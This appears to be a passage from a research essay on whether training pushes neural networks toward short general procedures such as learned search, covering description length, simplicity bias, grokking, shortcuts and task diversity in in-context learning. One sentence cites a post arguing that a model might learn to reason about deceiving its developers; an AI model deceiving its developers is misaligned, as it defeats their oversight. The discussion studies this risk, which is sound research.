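*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) measures both the length of the network and the length of the data encoded with it, for small networks that predict the next symbol in strings from artificial languages. An evolutionary search started from networks that already solved each task perfectly, made random changes, and kept the networks that scored better. For a tiny fragment of English, minimizing the total length produced a network of 414 bits, with 2,232 bits for the data. Optimizing only the fit, with a limit on network size, produced a network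 of 2,625 bits, with 2,142 bits for the data. The larger network was therefore 2,211 bits longer but shortened the data by only 90 bits. On a test set of all sentences up to a certain length, the larger network's loss was 39% above the best possible value, while the smaller network's was 2% above it.

However, a heuristic can be the shortest solution even when an exact rule exists, if the difference seldom shows up in the training data. For a language of matching parentheses and brackets, the search replaced a perfect 579-bit network with a slightly wrong 327-bit one. The errors added only nine bits on the training data, far less than the 252 bits saved. With much more data, the exact network would have been shorter overall.

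**Solomonoff's prior**, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, uses program length to assign probabilities to data. Each program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The probability of data x is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x, and the shortest of these programs dominate the sum.

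Small differences in length therefore have large effects on weight. At 131 destinations, Beth's solution is 50 bits shorter than the library and gets about a quadrillion times its weight. At 129 it is 50 bits longer, and the library is favored by the same ratio. As destinations were added, an ideal learner of this kind would switch from the library to Beth's solution almost at once, but whether real networks minimize length at all has to be tested by experiment.

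Learning theory has a counterpart to the falling cost per task. Baxter (2019), in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 1996, asked how much information a learner needs per task when it learns n related tasks together. Baxter's example is face recognition. A network that starts from nothing may need thousands of pictures to recognize one person, while a learner that already knows how faces vary needs only a handful. For large n, the information per task is approximately

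a + b × (log n) / n,

where a is what a task requires once the learner knows what the tasks have in common, and b depends on how many numbers it takes to describe that common structure. Beth's average behaves similarly: it is 1,050 bits per destination for ten destinations and 60 bits for a thousand. Baxter assumes that all the tasks come from one source, and that the true common structure is among the possibilities the learner considers. A learner who knows that structure from the outset gains nothing by learning many tasks together.

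### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. If the language includes a street map, the fixed part of Beth's program might shrink to 2,000 bits, and the general procedure would be the shortest for nine or more destinations. If planning is awkward to express in the language, the fixed part might take 40,000 bits, and the general procedure would be the shortest only for 731 or more. An argument from simplicity would be weak if anyone could reverse it by choosing another language.

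The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. This is because a program in the first language also runs in the second once we add an interpreter, and we need only one interpreter for any number of tasks. So a change of language can change how many tasks it takes for a general procedure to become shorter than special rules, but a procedure that saves bits on every task will still become shorter eventually. As Grünwald notes, this result is of little help with small datasets. An interpreter of several thousand bits would be negligible across a million tasks, but with only a hundred tasks it could determine which solution is shorter.

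A neural network's solution is stored in its weights, and counting their bits involves choices too. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They proved that suitable measures of a transformer's length come within a constant of the shortest possible description as the network's size and running time grow without limit. They also tried one such measure on parity, the task of telling whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Their hand-built solution took about 870 bits, while training from random weights produced one of 2.8 million bits. Both were always right on the training data, but on sequences of unfamiliar lengths the hand-built solution scored 100% and the trained one 60%. So a network can represent a short general solution even when training fails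 to find it.

Each layer of an ordinary network also has its own weights, so the network may have to store a step of search again in every layer that performs it, whereas a programmer can write the step once and repeat it in a loop. Shaw and colleagues found that without shared weights, their upper bound on the length grows with the number of layers. Suppose 8,000 of the general procedure's 10,000 bits describe one step, and ten layers each need a copy. The fixed part of the procedure's length grows to 82,000 bits, and the procedure becomes shorter than the library after 1,570 tasks instead of 130.

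Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that the result also depends on how precisely one writes down the weights. They use the prequential code, which avoids writing down the weights. A sender wants to transmit the correct labels for some inputs that the receiver already has. Both start with the same untrained network and the same training recipe. The first labels take many bits to send because the network cannot predict them. Both sides then train on those labels, so the next batch takes fewer bits, and the process repeats. The total number of bits sent, minus the number the finished network would have needed for the same labels, measures how much the network had to learn. This method removes the arbitrary choice of precision, but the network's design and the training recipe still act as the description language. Yang and colleagues add that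 researchers dispute whether arguments from simplicity apply to very large networks.

### Facts that no procedure can supply

Much of what a model stores may be facts. A model can't work out the capital of Peru or a company's phone number by reasoning, so it must store them if it needs them. Finzi and colleagues divide the information in a dataset into structure, which a program can capture, and a remainder that nobody could predict with the computing power available. In a typical dataset, the structure takes up orders of magnitude fewer bits than the remainder, and even the structure includes recurring facts that have nothing to do with problem-solving.

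Suppose each destination comes with 5,000 bits of prices, opening hours and door codes. At 1,000 destinations the totals become 5,300,000 bits for the bundle, 5,103,500 for the library and 5,060,000 for the general procedure. The break-even points stay the same, because every total includes the same 5,000 bits per destination, but the general procedure's saving over the bundle falls from 80% to less than 5%. This makes no difference under Solomonoff's weighting, which depends only on the absolute number of bits. But a training process that minimizes length only roughly could easily miss such a small percentage saving.

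Some facts also follow from others. The law of falling bodies, for example, reduces a table of heights and times to a formula and a list of small corrections. Other facts are useful for several tasks, as the boiling point of water is in cooking and chemistry. A bundle would store such a fact separately for each task, but a common store of facts would avoid this without a general procedure. Facts therefore give little reason to prefer a bundle, but they make a library more attractive.

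### When a library is enough

Between 18 and 129 destinations, the reasoning that rules out the bundle also rules out the general procedure. If real training falls in that range, compression supports only the weaker version of the argument.

A modern language model trains on far more than 131 tasks, but that doesn't settle whether one general procedure is shorter, because the 131 came from made-up numbers. There is also no agreed way to count tasks. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that one can divide the same environment into instances at several levels. Chess, for example, could count as one task or as a separate task for each position.

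A system could also have both parts and a master process. Suppose Beth also learns the third driver's stretches of road and plans with them as units. This might raise the fixed length to 12,000 bits and lower the bits added per destination to 30. The combination is then the shortest method for 122 or more destinations, and Beth's original method is never the shortest. By the definitions used here, the combination is still a general procedure because one process does all the planning, but most of its bits may well be in the parts. Finzi and colleagues give a real example of a reusable part, the induction head. This small mechanism in language models works on text about any subject. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again.

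There is also a mathematical limit on how general a short procedure can be. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, first published in 2006, Legg (2018) considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next symbol. He proves that a program able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. For any predictor, he constructs a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of the one predicted. The program for this sequence contains the predictor and a few extra instructions, so it is hardly longer than the predictor. A general procedure of 10,000 bits must therefore get every symbol wrong on some sequence that takes little more than 10,000 bits to describe.

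The theorem rules out a short procedure that can learn everything, but few proponents claim to expect one. Legg also shows that very simple predictors can learn some sequences of unlimited complexity. For example, a short program can learn any repeating pattern, however long and irregular the repeated part. The main proof constructs sequences to defeat one particular predictor. There is no reason to expect such sequences in nature, although an opponent who can simulate a player's decisions might produce something similar.

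### Short programs can be slow

Hubinger and colleagues regard search as a compressed way of storing good actions. Their example is a long, complicated maze. Listing every turn takes many bits, but a program that finds a path through any maze is fairly short. If the pressure toward short descriptions is strong enough, training on this one maze could produce a program that solves all mazes. The comparison so far ignores running time, which matters most for procedures that search.

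They also sketch a model of when search pays off. It measures selection in bits, so that each bit halves the number of options. Training has P bits of selection to spend on N situations that each require a different response. It can prepare responses in advance, or it can spend f(x) bits on building a system that does x bits of selection by itself in every situation. The total for each situation is then

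(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000, and each bit of selection that the system does by itself takes ten bits to build, up to a maximum of 100. With five situations, preparation alone provides 200 bits for each, while using everything for search provides only 100. With 100 situations, preparation provides just 10 bits for each and search still provides 100. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that every situation requires a completely different response, so preparing for one never helps with another. That assumption matters here because it leaves out the library of shared parts.

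Finding a path through a maze is a convenient example because the program is both short and fast. A short program could also play perfect chess by trying every possible continuation to the end of the game, but in practice it would never finish its first move. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, whose game rules and learning algorithm are both simple to describe. By Kolmogorov's measure, the trained network therefore contains almost no information beyond them. Yet the network is large, and nobody could play at its level in reasonable time with the rules alone.

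Finzi and colleagues therefore count only programs that finish within a time limit, and choose the one that minimizes the length of the program plus the bits needed to encode its errors. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbors, shows how much the time limit can change which program is best. A predictor with unlimited time does best by applying the rule again and again, but one with limited time has to learn about the objects that emerge, such as small patterns that travel across the grid, and how they behave when they meet.

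The most serious difficulty for premise 2 is probably limited computing time. The laws that all domains share may be short, but a system without time to work out their consequences must store many regularities about each domain instead. AlphaZero used the same search method for chess, shogi and Go, but it needed a separately trained network to judge positions in each game. In terms of the drivers example, each task required far more than 50 bits.

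How much slowness should count against a program depends on the measure. **Levin's measure** adds the logarithm of the running time to the length:

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }.

The logarithm comes from a method of solving any problem whose answers are easy to check. The method runs all programs side by side and gives each program of length l a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the total time. A program that needs t steps therefore finishes after about 2ˡ × t total steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is l + log₂ t. For example, a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps produces its answer after about a billion total steps.

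Running time adds very little to this measure. Taking a trillion steps instead of a thousand adds only 30 bits. Imagine 100 safes, each with a 40-bit combination. Storing the combinations takes 4,000 bits. A short program could instead try every combination on every safe. That takes about a hundred trillion attempts, but they add only about 50 bits to the program's score. With a single safe, search has no advantage, because the attempts add at least 40 bits, as much as storing the combination. Levin's measure therefore still favors a general procedure when there are many tasks, even if the procedure is far too slow to use in practice.

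Real AI systems face much tighter limits. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on length to favor learned search. They expected a penalty on running time to favor heuristics, because training can do the work once in advance and store the results. They also conjectured that the smallest circuit for a problem never performs search of its own. A more pessimistic follow-up post, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that even a heavy time penalty would not reliably exclude a model that reasons about how to deceive its developers, since the model might have learned how to learn.

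A language model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can run in sequence when computing a single word. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each step of a search takes one layer, and every step depends on the result of the one before. The model cannot run a 5,000-step search while computing one word, even if the search procedure takes very few bits to describe, but it can easily use a stored heuristic.

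Long written reasoning relaxes this limit. The model runs through all its layers again for each word it writes, and the text so far holds the intermediate results. With 100 layers, a thousand words allow up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the ability to save and recall information would favor learned search for this reason. Written reasoning also removes the need for a separate copy of each step in every layer, because the model uses the same weights for every word. Shaw and colleagues note that the description then stays the same length however many steps the model takes.

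The extra words still take time on every question, so heuristics keep an advantage for tasks that come up often. For example, people who can multiply any two numbers on paper still memorize that seven times eight is fifty-six.

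## Do neural networks prefer simple solutions, and do simple solutions generalize?

Training may never produce a general procedure, even if that procedure is the shortest solution to a set of tasks, because gradient descent does not measure length and a large network can usually reach a perfect training score in an enormous number of ways. Premise 3 therefore depends on a **simplicity bias**, a tendency for training to find, among all the solutions that fit the training data, one with a short description.

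### Networks with random weights

Some of the clearest evidence comes from untrained networks. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies a small network that takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a list of 128 outputs fully describes what the network computes, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible lists.

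The researchers set the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each list came up. If all lists were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. In fact some kept recurring. The curve that fits their counts gives the most common list about 1% of all draws, and makes it about 10³⁹ times as likely as the rarest. (Ten billion draws reveal only the top of that range, and the rest is extrapolation.)

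The common lists were simple. The researchers measured this with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression and roughly counts the new patterns that turn up as one reads the list from left to right. The probability of a function f with complexity K(f) stayed below a limit that falls exponentially,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function. Other measures gave similar results, including the size of the smallest logical formula that produces the list.

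The usual explanation for why neural networks prefer simple functions is that these functions take up more volume in the space of possible weights. This space has one dimension per weight, so each setting of the weights is a point, and each function occupies the region of settings that produce it. A simple function constrains few of the weights and leaves the others fairly free, so its region is large. Solomonoff's prior, which picks a program's bits by coin toss, favors short programs for much the same reason, since the tosses after a short program ends can come out any way. If gradient descent starts at a random point and stops when it reaches a region that fits the data, it should usually stop in a large one.

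### Does gradient descent behave like random choice?

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested that last step. They trained a network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell odd from even, repeated this up to a million times from different starting weights, and recorded how each trained network labeled 100 new images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as odd or even, and more than half of them contain between 47 and 53 mistakes. Yet 90% of the trained networks produced one of just a few tens of labelings.

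The researchers then estimated the result of drawing weights at random, without gradient descent, and keeping only networks that fit all 10,000 training images. Sampling this way would take far too long, so they used a standard approximation that treats the layers as infinitely wide. The same few tens of labelings again made up 90% of the total. The average error was 1.61%, compared with 1.88% for the trained networks. Most of the preference was apparently already present in the network's design before training.

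A correlation of this kind doesn't show whether simplicity bias makes networks generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, went further by changing the strength of the bias. In one type of network, starting with more widely spread weights weakens the bias, making complex functions more common. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 inputs from the earlier seven-input task and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the weaker bias did much worse than those with the stronger bias when the true function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Wider initial spreads also hurt performance on two standard sets of photographs and digits.

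The bias toward simple functions has to be very strong because there are so many complex ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. In ordinary networks, the probability of each one falls as about 2⁻ᴷ, which cancels the growth, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability fell only as 2 to the power of −0.8K, functions of complexity 100 would together be 1,024 times as likely as functions of complexity 50. The bias in the most weakly biased network tested was not strong enough, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one.

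Volume explains only part of why trained networks generalize, though. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, which let them estimate how many of the networks that fit the training data reach each level of accuracy on new images. With 30 training images of digits, the typical network that fit them all classified 28.5% of new digits correctly, while the network found by gradient descent classified 58.7% correctly. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. In most of their comparisons the gap shrank with more data, which is consistent with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images, but it was still several percentage points with the largest training sets.

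All these networks are tiny by current standards. Goldblum and colleagues found only a very small preference for simple long sequences in untrained GPT-2 models. Mingard and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that much of the recent progress in systems like GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm adds. The preference also depends on design choices. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites evidence that transformers are more biased toward simplicity than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, and that the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input can strengthen or weaken the bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that researchers have built networks that favor complexity.

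### Grokking: from memorizing to calculating

Premise 3 predicts that a network will switch from a bundle of special cases to a general method. Random sampling shows which functions are common, but it does not show this switch. The best-known example of the switch is **grokking**, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. A small network first fits its training examples perfectly while failing on new ones, and then, after much more training on the same examples, starts getting the new ones right.

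The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and worked out what it had learned.

At first the network memorized. It answered every training pair correctly and did very badly on the other pairs. After thousands of further passes through the same data it had a method that works for all pairs, based on trigonometry. The network turns each number into an angle, as if moving a hand around a dial. For a whole number k it uses w = 2πk/113 and represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb. It then combines them with the school identity

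cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and a similar one for the sine. Finally it gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k, and only the correct answer does well on all of them.

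Nanda and colleagues also found that this method had been developing internally while the network's accuracy on new pairs was still poor. That accuracy improved when the memorized answers faded.

Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a reason for the change, also in 2023. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so weights stay large only if that reduces the network's errors. The memorizing solution and the general one both answer the training pairs correctly, but the general one can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network toward it. Memorizing requires larger weights with each additional example, unlike the trigonometric method. Alice's routes and Beth's map differ in the same way, except that their size is measured in bits.

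The account predicts that below a critical number of training examples, memorizing requires smaller weights than generalizing. A network that has already grokked should therefore go back to memorizing if training continues on a small enough set. Varma and colleagues observed this and named it ungrokking.

Later work found that grokking does not require the weights to shrink. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, while their weights grew throughout training. Weight size does seem to affect when grokking happens. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) summarizes work in which researchers shortened or removed the delay before generalization by setting the overall size of the weights directly.

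The trigonometric method has held up better. Other researchers had found a different algorithm for the same task in some networks, but *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same kind of periodic computation under every learning rule it tested that led to grokking. Networks can use this same short method but store it quite differently. Standard training spread the computation over the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer, and an alternative rule spread it over about 235.

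Grokking shows that a small network can replace stored answers with a general algorithm even when the training score doesn't require it. But the new pairs used to test the network come from the same addition table as the training pairs. The network has learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, and the result is no evidence that it could add on one with 114.

### When the simplest fit is a shortcut

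Simplicity bias favors the simplest rule that fits the training data, which may not be the rule the developers intended. In the 2025 seven-input experiments, the function that networks with a strong simplicity bias learned most often was typically simpler than the true one.

In an early demonstration in 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues joined images of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles so that either one was enough to identify the correct label. The networks relied on the digit and ignored the photograph. When the researchers scrambled the digits, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, even though the photographs still indicated the correct labels. A rule that fits the training data but fails when conditions change in this way is called a **shortcut**.

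Description length can predict when a network will stop using a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-part code, in which a rule's total description length is its length plus the extra bits needed to correct its errors, which grow with the number of examples. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shortcut is 100 bits long and needs 0.3 extra bits per example, while a reliable rule is 1,000 bits long and needs 0.1. The shortcut has the lower total up to 900 / 0.2 = 4,500 examples, and the reliable rule has the lower total after that.

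The researchers tested this by training networks to tell small digits from large ones in images where the digit's color was an easy but unreliable clue. Networks switched from one feature to another at training set sizes that closely tracked the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976 across all the experiments. But the researchers measured a rule's length by how much data a network needs to learn it, so the result partly amounts to finding that networks use the features they learn easily.

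More data did not always help. The images also contained a watermark from a large set of patterns, which predicted the label very well but only in the settings that produced the training data. With enough examples, memorizing the watermarks became worthwhile, and the networks began to rely on them instead of the digit's shape. In the invented example, a third rule of 11,000 bits with no errors would take over at 100,000 examples, so reliable behavior would occur only between 4,500 and 100,000 examples.

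*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends almost the reverse of Occam's razor. If engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, a trivial solution to it is probably a shortcut, and developers should distrust it.

### Shortcuts in step-by-step reasoning

One could reply that the networks in these experiments classified images, which often contain superficial clues, and that a system trained to reason in explicit steps would have to learn the steps. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using nested arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result. In add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is reduced to 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

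The experiment compared two ways of presenting the same worked solutions to the same kind of six-layer transformer. In the ordinary chain-of-thought format, the model writes all its steps in one long text and can look back at all of them. In the recursive format, it starts a blank text for each subproblem, solves it there, and copies only the answer back to the text containing the larger problem.

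Both formats led to nearly perfect accuracy on new problems like those in training, but the recursive one needed fewer examples. The researchers then limited training to solutions of at most 595 tokens (words and symbols) and tested the models on longer ones. The table gives the share of correct final answers.

| Length of solution, as a multiple of the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursive |
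| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Most answers are single digits, so 10% is roughly what guessing would achieve. Part of the recursive model's decline at the end came from individual pages longer than any in training.

Yang and colleagues built shortcuts into the training problems to find out what the chain-of-thought model had learned. In one problem, the model had to compute z, square it twice, and add a number y. In training, they always chose y so that the final answer equaled z. If z is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which leaves a remainder of 1, and y is 2, so the answer is 3. The model could therefore get the right answer by doing the arithmetic or by copying the z it had written down earlier. At test time, they chose y freely.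 If z is 3 and y is 5, the correct answer is 6, but copying still gives 3.

The chain-of-thought model scored 100% on problems with the planted pattern but 7.0% without it, when 92.7% of its answers were the copied value. The recursive model scored 87.3% without the pattern. Another shortcut depended on whether the final answer of a yes-or-no problem stood at an even or odd position in the text. When the researchers reversed that pattern, the chain-of-thought model was right 9.7% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Across all six planted shortcuts, its accuracy ranged from 0.3% to 14.7%, and the recursive model's from 86.0% to 99.7%.

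The chain-of-thought model did not lack the ability to represent the correct rule. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer that sees the whole text can imitate the recursive one with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more weights. Their explanation is about selection. Imagine an ideal learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

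(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where L is the length of the rule in bits. For a correct rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.7%. For a shortcut of 100 bits that also fits every example, it is 0.07%. The ideal learner takes the shortcut, and the standard theory approves, because the theory covers only examples from the same source.

They also prove that such a learner must fail on familiar material. Suppose the rule it picks is shorter than every rule that fits the data using only the current subproblem. Then the rule answers at least one subproblem correctly inside a training text but incorrectly when the subproblem appears alone. If it gave the same answers in both cases, it would itself fit the data using only the current subproblem, so it would have to be shorter than itself, which is impossible.

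The blank page prevents this shortcut because a model that never sees the earlier z cannot copy it. Once the recursive model has learned to solve a subproblem, changes to the surrounding text cannot affect its answer, though this guarantee does not extend to new kinds of subproblems. But the researchers knew which information was irrelevant and designed the format to hide it. In the argument from shared structure, training is supposed to find the right division into subproblems without that help.

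The experiment is limited evidence about large models. The networks were small, the shortcuts held in every training example, and the researchers did not measure the length of what the networks had learned. More varied training data would have contained exceptions to the planted patterns, so the shortcuts would not have fit it.

### Which kind of simplicity?

The argument works only if training favors a short description of the whole solution, in which a procedure used for a thousand tasks counts only once. Researchers mostly haven't measured this. The Lempel-Ziv score in the seven-input experiments measures the simplicity of the list of answers, which reveals little about the procedure that produced it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical essay, makes the related point that any learner that can be run prefers simplicity relative to some particular computable measure rather than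 true Kolmogorov complexity.

This difference affects whether we should expect networks to learn search. A few lines of code can produce the digits of π, but a file compressor finds almost no pattern in them. Similarly, a short planning program can produce a long list of good moves that looks patternless. If a network favors answers with visible patterns, that gives us no particular reason to expect it to learn the planning program.

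The parity task shows that the two kinds of simplicity can differ in practice, since training did not find the short general solution that Shaw and colleagues wrote by hand. Researchers who study transformers often measure simplicity by average sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when one symbol of the input changes. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) cites findings that transformers learn functions of low sensitivity and struggle with parity, which is as complex as a function can be by this measure because changing any symbol reverses the answer.

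*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that choosing the network with the smallest weights already strongly favors short programs. If so, weight size may link the account of grokking by Varma and colleagues to the kind of simplicity the argument depends on. But the result applies to the smallest weights that can solve the task, and gradient descent may stop well before it reaches them, as it did in the networks that grokked while their weights were growing.

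The experiments also mostly train a network on one task at a time, but a general procedure saves bits by being used on many tasks.

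## How varied must training be before a network learns a general solution?

Researchers can test whether many tasks push a network toward one shared method by training the same small network repeatedly, each time on more tasks. Most of these experiments use **in-context learning**, in which a network solves a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. For example, a language model learns in context when it reads three invented words with their meanings and then uses the words correctly.

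The researchers train a transformer on a fixed number of tasks from one family. Each input contains worked examples from one task, followed by a question from the same task. The transformer can do well on the training tasks either by storing all of them and using the examples to recognize which one it has been given, or by learning a method that gets the answer from the examples alone. Only the method works on new tasks from the family, so the researchers test the transformer on new tasks to find out which solution it has learned.

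### From stored tasks to a way of learning

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they picked one random way to scramble the pixels, applied it to every image, and reassigned the ten labels, so every 3 might be labeled 7. A transformer read labeled images from one task and predicted the label of the next image.

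The network's behavior went through three stages as the number of training tasks grew. With few tasks, it answered well from the first image and did not improve as it read more examples. With more tasks, it improved as it read, but only on training tasks, which suggests it was using the examples to identify the task. With at least 8,192 tasks, it also improved on tasks it had never seen.

The learned method also worked on other kinds of images. The table compares ordinary gradient descent with a transformer trained only on tasks made from digits, after each had seen 99 labeled examples. Guessing would score about 10%.

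| Test images | Transformer trained on digits | Gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Color photographs of animals and vehicles | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The transition from memorizing to generalizing was abrupt. Kirsch and colleagues trained 32 networks on each number of tasks, each with a different random seed. Near 6,000 tasks, almost every network had either memorized the tasks or learned the general method. With more tasks than that, all of them learned the general method.

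More variety also made training harder. On one set of tasks, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply, and adding tasks lengthened this plateau. Using the same assignment of labels in part of each batch removed the plateau. The network could memorize that assignment first and still went on to learn the general method, so a little memorization may make a general solution easier to learn.

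### Fitting lines

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem for which they could calculate what an ideal learner would do, which is hard with images. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An input x is also a list of eight numbers. The output y is found by multiplying each number in x by the matching number in w, adding the results, and then adding some random noise. The transformer sees up to 16 such pairs and has to predict each y before seeing it.

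In one dimension, y is just w times x plus noise. Suppose training contained only two tasks, w = 1 and w = 3, and a new task has w = 2. The network sees the examples x = 1, y = 2.2 and x = 2, y = 4.1. A predictor that knows only the two training tasks weights each by how well it fits the examples. With the noise variance used in the study, 0.25, it puts 96% of the weight on w = 3 and estimates w as 2.92. The alternative is ridge regression, a standard method that assumes w could be any number and considers values near zero somewhat more likely. In one dimension its estimate is

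Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25) = 10.4 / 5.25 = 1.98.

The predictor that stores the two training tasks would do better on them because it can rule out every other value of w, so training rewards memorizing.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer did almost exactly as well as the best memorizing predictor and failed on new tasks. With more tasks it moved toward ridge regression, even though this made its training score slightly worse than it could have been. Training on more examples of the same tasks brought the transformer closer to memorizing when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, but closer to ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more.

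The threshold depended on the network and its training as well as the problem. Stronger weight decay lowered it, while extra layers, wider layers or more dimensions raised it. A smaller transformer crossed it at about 2,900 tasks. Mathematical work on simplified transformers also gives different figures for different designs. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) derived a sharp transition at a number of tasks proportional to the number of dimensions. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single-layer linear model needs only a small number of tasks. For curved relationships, *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) found that even the order of two processing steps affects how well a network memorizes a small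 set of tasks.

### Lack of space or lack of time?

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, studied these thresholds in an even simpler task and found that they were not caused by the network running out of room to store tasks. Lack of room is the obvious explanation, and it would also explain why smaller networks switch to the general solution sooner.

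Each item on a list consisted of 63 random numbers and had a randomly assigned label of +1 or −1. An input contained 100 labeled items from the list, followed by a copy of one of them without its label. The network could recall the missing label from training or copy it from the matching item in the input. Inputs with new items tested copying, and inputs without the matching item tested recall.

Networks learned to recall when trained on far fewer than 10,000 item-label pairs, and to copy when trained on far more. Near 10,000, some runs learned to copy fairly early and others never did, with few in between. When trained by itself, the part of the network that does the recalling could memorize lists of every size tested, from 500 to 50,000 pairs, so it still had plenty of capacity at 10,000.

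Nguyen and Reddy explained the result with a model of two independent circuits whose outputs add up to the answer. The recall circuit is a **multilayer perceptron**, a stack of layers with no mechanism for comparing items, and it receives only the final item. The copying circuit is an attention head, the part of a transformer that compares positions in the input and passes information between them. Two numbers describe the copying circuit: β measures how strongly the head attends to the matching item over the others, and w measures how much that item's label contributes to the answer.

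With N items in the input, the matching item gets a share of the head's attention equal to

e^β / (e^β + N − 1).

For 100 items, this is 1% when β is 0, 50% when β is 4.6 and 99% when β is 9.2. At the start of training, the head therefore reads almost nothing but irrelevant labels. While β and w are small, gradient descent changes them at the rates

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w) and dβ/dt = (c₁/N)we^β,

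where c₁ is the average probability that the recall circuit still gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is another number between 0 and 1. Growth is very slow at first because of the division by N. But a larger β makes both numbers grow faster, so after a long wait copying appears suddenly.

Meanwhile the recall circuit is learning labels, which lowers c₁. Fewer errors remain, so gradient descent strengthens copying less. If the recall circuit learns the whole list first, c₁ falls to nearly zero and copying never develops. The two circuits share no parts in this model, but either can prevent the other from developing by producing correct answers first.

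Nguyen and Reddy found that the time needed to memorize a list grows roughly as the number of pairs to the power of 0.7, so doubling the list multiplies the time by about 1.6. The time needed to learn copying grows in proportion to N and doesn't depend on the length of the list. Setting the two times equal predicts that the threshold grows as N to the power of 1.43. They measured 1.41 in the full transformer, which is strong evidence for their explanation. The model also explains why identical training can end in two different ways. The time needed to learn copying depends exponentially on the starting value of β, so near the threshold, small random differences in that value decide which circuit develops first.

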